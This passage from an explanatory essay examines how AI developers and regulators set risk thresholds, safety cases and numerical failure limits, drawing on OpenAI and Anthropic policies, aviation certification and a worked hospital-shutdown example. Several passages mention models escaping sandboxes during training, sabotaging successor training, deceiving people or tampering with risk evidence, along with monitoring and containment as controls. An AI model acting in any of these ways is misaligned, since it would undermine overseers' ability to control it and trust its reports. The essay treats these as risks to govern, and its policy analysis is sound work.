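Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk. OpenAI publicly summarizes its framework for the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers California's law on frontier AI.

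OpenAI makes a "systemic risk acceptance determination" to decide whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. It considers the scale and probability of harm, adds a safety margin, and does not deploy the model if the risk is too high. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI gives no maximum probability for such an incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would accept a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

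Counting harm by incident can also hide a frequent failure. In the earlier hospital example, the model caused one shutdown a day, and a shutdown that didn't spread killed 0.1 patients on average. That is about 36 deaths a year, but no single incident would kill anywhere near 50 patients.

OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. A developer that accepts a risk because a hazardous condition is rare could use such a record to state how rare the condition must remain. For example, it could promise to reconsider the risk if more than ten hospitals connect the model to their networks.

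California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine may discourage companies from setting numerical limits, because a regulator can enforce a promise of fewer than one dangerous failure in a million sessions much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

In a study at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on stating the maximum risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without defining them. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same people, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI. Some companies have also revised their frameworks since. Still, anyone can check whether a framework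 contains a number, and OpenAI's newer framework gives none for the probability of harm.

### Thresholds for what a model could do

Developers mostly set thresholds for what a model is capable of, rather than limits on how often it causes harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the highest tier, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A model reaches this tier for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

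OpenAI applied the higher threshold in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based this on tests and expert assessments of what Astra could do, not on how many people might use it for an attack.

A developer therefore can't discount for exposure when applying a capability threshold. The threshold resembles the FAA's conditional limit for rocket launches, where the operator assumes that the rocket fails and calculates the consequences. At the next stage, OpenAI estimates how likely severe harm is after safeguards, and a developer could apply a discount there.

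These thresholds make most sense for misuse, because someone who wants to attack a power grid will look for the strongest model available. They are a poor guide to accidents, because shutting down a hospital network may take only one command, which a fairly weak model could send by mistake. That model could be below every capability threshold and still cause a shutdown in 1 of every 1,000 sessions with access to the network.

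Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly addresses this by using "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and later perhaps in governments. The threshold depends on whether such a setting exists, even if most of the model's other users give it only routine tasks.

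Anthropic recommends that developers who cross this threshold make "a strong argument" that their systems won't carry out such sabotage, but it doesn't specify a failure rate. Anthropic says it can't yet describe in detail which tests or safeguards will be enough, and admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

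Anthropic's commitments have also changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of the policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each capability level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

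Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses in between for certain new models, such as a significantly more capable model released to the public. Increased use of an existing model doesn't lead to an extra analysis. If the number of hospitals using the same model grew from ten to 1,000 in a month, Anthropic's stated schedule wouldn't require a new assessment until the next regular report.

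In September 2026, OpenAI also said it would push for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such a law could catch dangerous models before anyone misuses them, but it would not control how often an ordinary model fails in a hospital unless it also included limits for particular uses.

### Safety cases before release and during training

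*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For AI, Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable of the harm, that controls would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

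Because a safety case applies only "in a given context", a case for a model that writes text on shopping websites doesn't support connecting the model to a hospital, even if hospitals would make up only one deployment in a million. The hospital deployment needs its own argument, although parts of the first may still apply.

A regulator or developer could also require a safety case before training continues, when the model has no customers yet. The danger at this stage comes from the company's own training and test runs, as in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and the early results for Astra had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that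 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards.

A developer would struggle to base a safety case for training on a measured failure rate. Suppose a training programme includes 10 million runs with tools, and the developer will accept at most a 5% chance that the model breaks out of its sandbox in any of them. The breakout rate must then be below about 1 in 200 million runs. By the rule of three, showing this would take 600 million runs without a breakout, 60 times as many as the programme itself. The safety case would have to rely mainly on containment that engineers can inspect and attack separately.

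Anthropic expects the argument that sabotage risk is low to change as models improve. At first it may be fairly simple, because a model can't do serious damage unnoticed. Later, the developer will probably need to restrict the model's access, monitor it, and provide evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

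### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation authorities face a similar problem with neural networks. Under DO-178, engineers trace each requirement to the software that implements it. This method is hard to apply to a trained network, which has no particular line of code for recognising a runway. Levy and Perl report that EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has set up a working group, in coordination with EASA, on how to certify neural networks for aircraft.

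Early research used formal verification, in which a computer program proves that a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. Researchers applied it to ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance network. Such a proof is especially useful for rare conditions because it covers a combination of speeds and positions that occurs once in a billion flights just as well as one that occurs daily, so nobody has to estimate how often each combination in the range occurs.

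The method becomes impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, and the verifier needs full access to the network and a precise rule to check. Engineers can specify that an aircraft must turn away from another aircraft at a certain distance and angle, but it is much harder to write a formula for every command that would be dangerous in a hospital.

### Proposals for a numerical limit

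Levy and Perl leave the choice of limit to a public authority because deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement. Since the limit would be public, anyone could repeat the test against it and either confirm or defeat the certificate. Levy and Perl also expect the choice of limit to affect who is liable for harm.

The authority would have to be careful about what its number covers, because Levy and Perl use the same Greek letter for both the range of inputs in which a system operates and the largest random change that testers make to an input. A certificate for "driving in rain" covers far more than one for photographs of rain with slightly altered pixels. The statistical method measures failures on the altered photographs, as the previous section explained.

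Wisakanto and colleagues propose a broader assessment of all the ways an AI system could harm society. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in bands, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Someone else then compares the report card with separate criteria for acceptable risk. This method suits new dangers that lack precise data, but the bands may be too wide to support a discount. Suppose the exposure is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, and the conditional failure rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The overall rate is then between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100 million. A limit of 1 in a billion falls within that range, so the assessment can't show whether the system passes.

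Part of their method resembles specific-risk analysis. Assessors set one feature of a system, such as its access to a particular service, to its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and look for harms that become possible. An assessor who did this for network access would examine the hospital case even if hardly any customers had connected a hospital.

Srivastava deals most directly with rarity. In R-BED, a harm counts as high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible, and a safeguard doesn't change that classification. A hospital shutdown remains high-consequence even if a gate blocks nearly every dangerous command. The gate can lower the estimated remaining risk only if someone has tested it.

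Under this classification, the developer can't fully deploy the system while an important claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved. The evidence can't come only from the team that built the system. The person who approves the system can't be the one who evaluated it or who runs the business using it.

Srivastava also allows restricted use while evidence is incomplete. But if the unresolved claim concerns a high-consequence harm, the developer must name a tested control, outside the model, that prevents the harm from reaching people. Limiting the share of users isn't enough because, Srivastava writes, an exposure percentage "limits scale; it is not a restriction on the pathway." If a developer gives the agent to only 1% of hospitals, patients at those hospitals face the same danger as they would under a full release.

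The rules for monitoring follow the same priority. Srivastava sorts systems into four classes by the severity of their consequences and four levels by exposure, or how widely people use them. In the two most severe classes, the amount of monitoring depends on severity and on the quality of the controls and evidence. Exposure affects monitoring only in the two milder classes.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | What happens when a condition is rare |
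|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Whoever uses the report card | The likelihood band falls, although assessors also examine the worst plausible level of access |
| Levy and Perl | A public authority | It depends on whether the authority sets a limit for that condition or for all inputs |
| Srivastava | The organisation using the method | The consequence class stays the same, and a small share of users doesn't count as a safeguard |

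R-BED is an untested method from a preprint by one independent researcher. Srivastava says most of its components are standard practice. A company could fill in every part of the record correctly and still have an unsafe system if its tests were poor. But the rule about exposure follows from the same reasoning as ISO's rule for optional car equipment, so it doesn't depend on a trial of the method.

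### What a certificate would have to state

No regulator issues a certificate for an AI model's failure rate in a rare condition. This table shows what one might contain for the hospital model, assuming 100 sessions with network access per hospital each day. The numbers are invented.

| Element | Hospital example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | One version of the model with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards | Srivastava |
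| Condition | The model can send commands to a hospital's network | Inference from Levy and Perl, who want the authority to fix the range of inputs |
| Harm | An unauthorised shutdown of a system used in patient care | Srivastava |
| Unit | One session with network access | Srivastava requires a stated unit; leaving out other sessions is an inference from ISO's rule on optional equipment |
| Conditional limit | 1 shutdown in 3.65 million such sessions | Inference from the FAA's limits on failures in a given condition |
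| Evidence for exposure | A continuous count of connected hospitals and sessions | Inference from the FAA's demand for data on how often a condition occurs |
| Limits on use | A gate outside the model that blocks shutdown commands | Srivastava |
| End of approval | A fixed date, or earlier if a listed change occurs | Srivastava; OpenAI also records conditions that could undo its reasons for accepting a risk |

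The conditional limit comes from what a hospital might tolerate. If it has 36,500 sessions a year and accepts one such shutdown in 100 years, the limit is 1 in 3.65 million sessions. Srivastava wants the limit fixed before testing, as do Levy and Perl, so that a developer can't choose one to fit its results. In Srivastava's method, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, not just the average in the test, has to be at or below the limit.

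By the rule of three, the developer would need about 11 million clean sessions to support this limit by testing the whole system. Testing the model and the gate separately would require far fewer tests. Suppose the model attempts a shutdown in at most 1 in 3,650 sessions, and the gate lets through at most 1 in 1,000 of those attempts. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 1 in 3.65 million sessions. The developer can support the first figure with about 11,000 clean sessions and the second with 3,000 blocked commands. If each result has 95% confidence, the developer can be at least 90% confident in both.

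The saving depends on testing the gate with commands that come from the model, along with any explanation it gives, because a command that misled the model may also mislead the gate. A model that rarely attempts a shutdown won't produce 3,000 examples by itself, so testers would have to provoke attempts, which may differ from spontaneous ones. Srivastava recommends treating two controls as possibly related unless a test shows otherwise. If one gate misses 1 command in 1,000 and a second misses 1 in 10,000, the first might also miss every command that the second misses, so the developer can claim only a combined miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

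A conditional limit makes the evidence about exposure less critical, but the certifier still needs that evidence to work out the total harm. Ten hospitals that each have one shutdown in 100 years would together have one every ten years, and 10,000 hospitals would have 100 a year. The certificate could therefore include a maximum number of hospitals, or a second limit on the total. US launch rules combine two limits in a similar way.

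Someone also has to decide which changes end the approval. Srivastava suggests rating each change as patch, minor or major, and each piece of evidence by how much it depends on the part that changed. If the developer replaces the model with a major new version, evidence that depends critically on the model would become invalid, and any approval that depends on that evidence would end. A minor change would require a new test, and a patch would require only a review.

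Srivastava acknowledges that this doesn't account for the build-up of many small changes. A developer that adjusts the hospital model's instructions every week makes 52 patches in a year, none of which would require a new test on its own. By then, the model could behave quite differently from the one that passed. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on the accumulated change.
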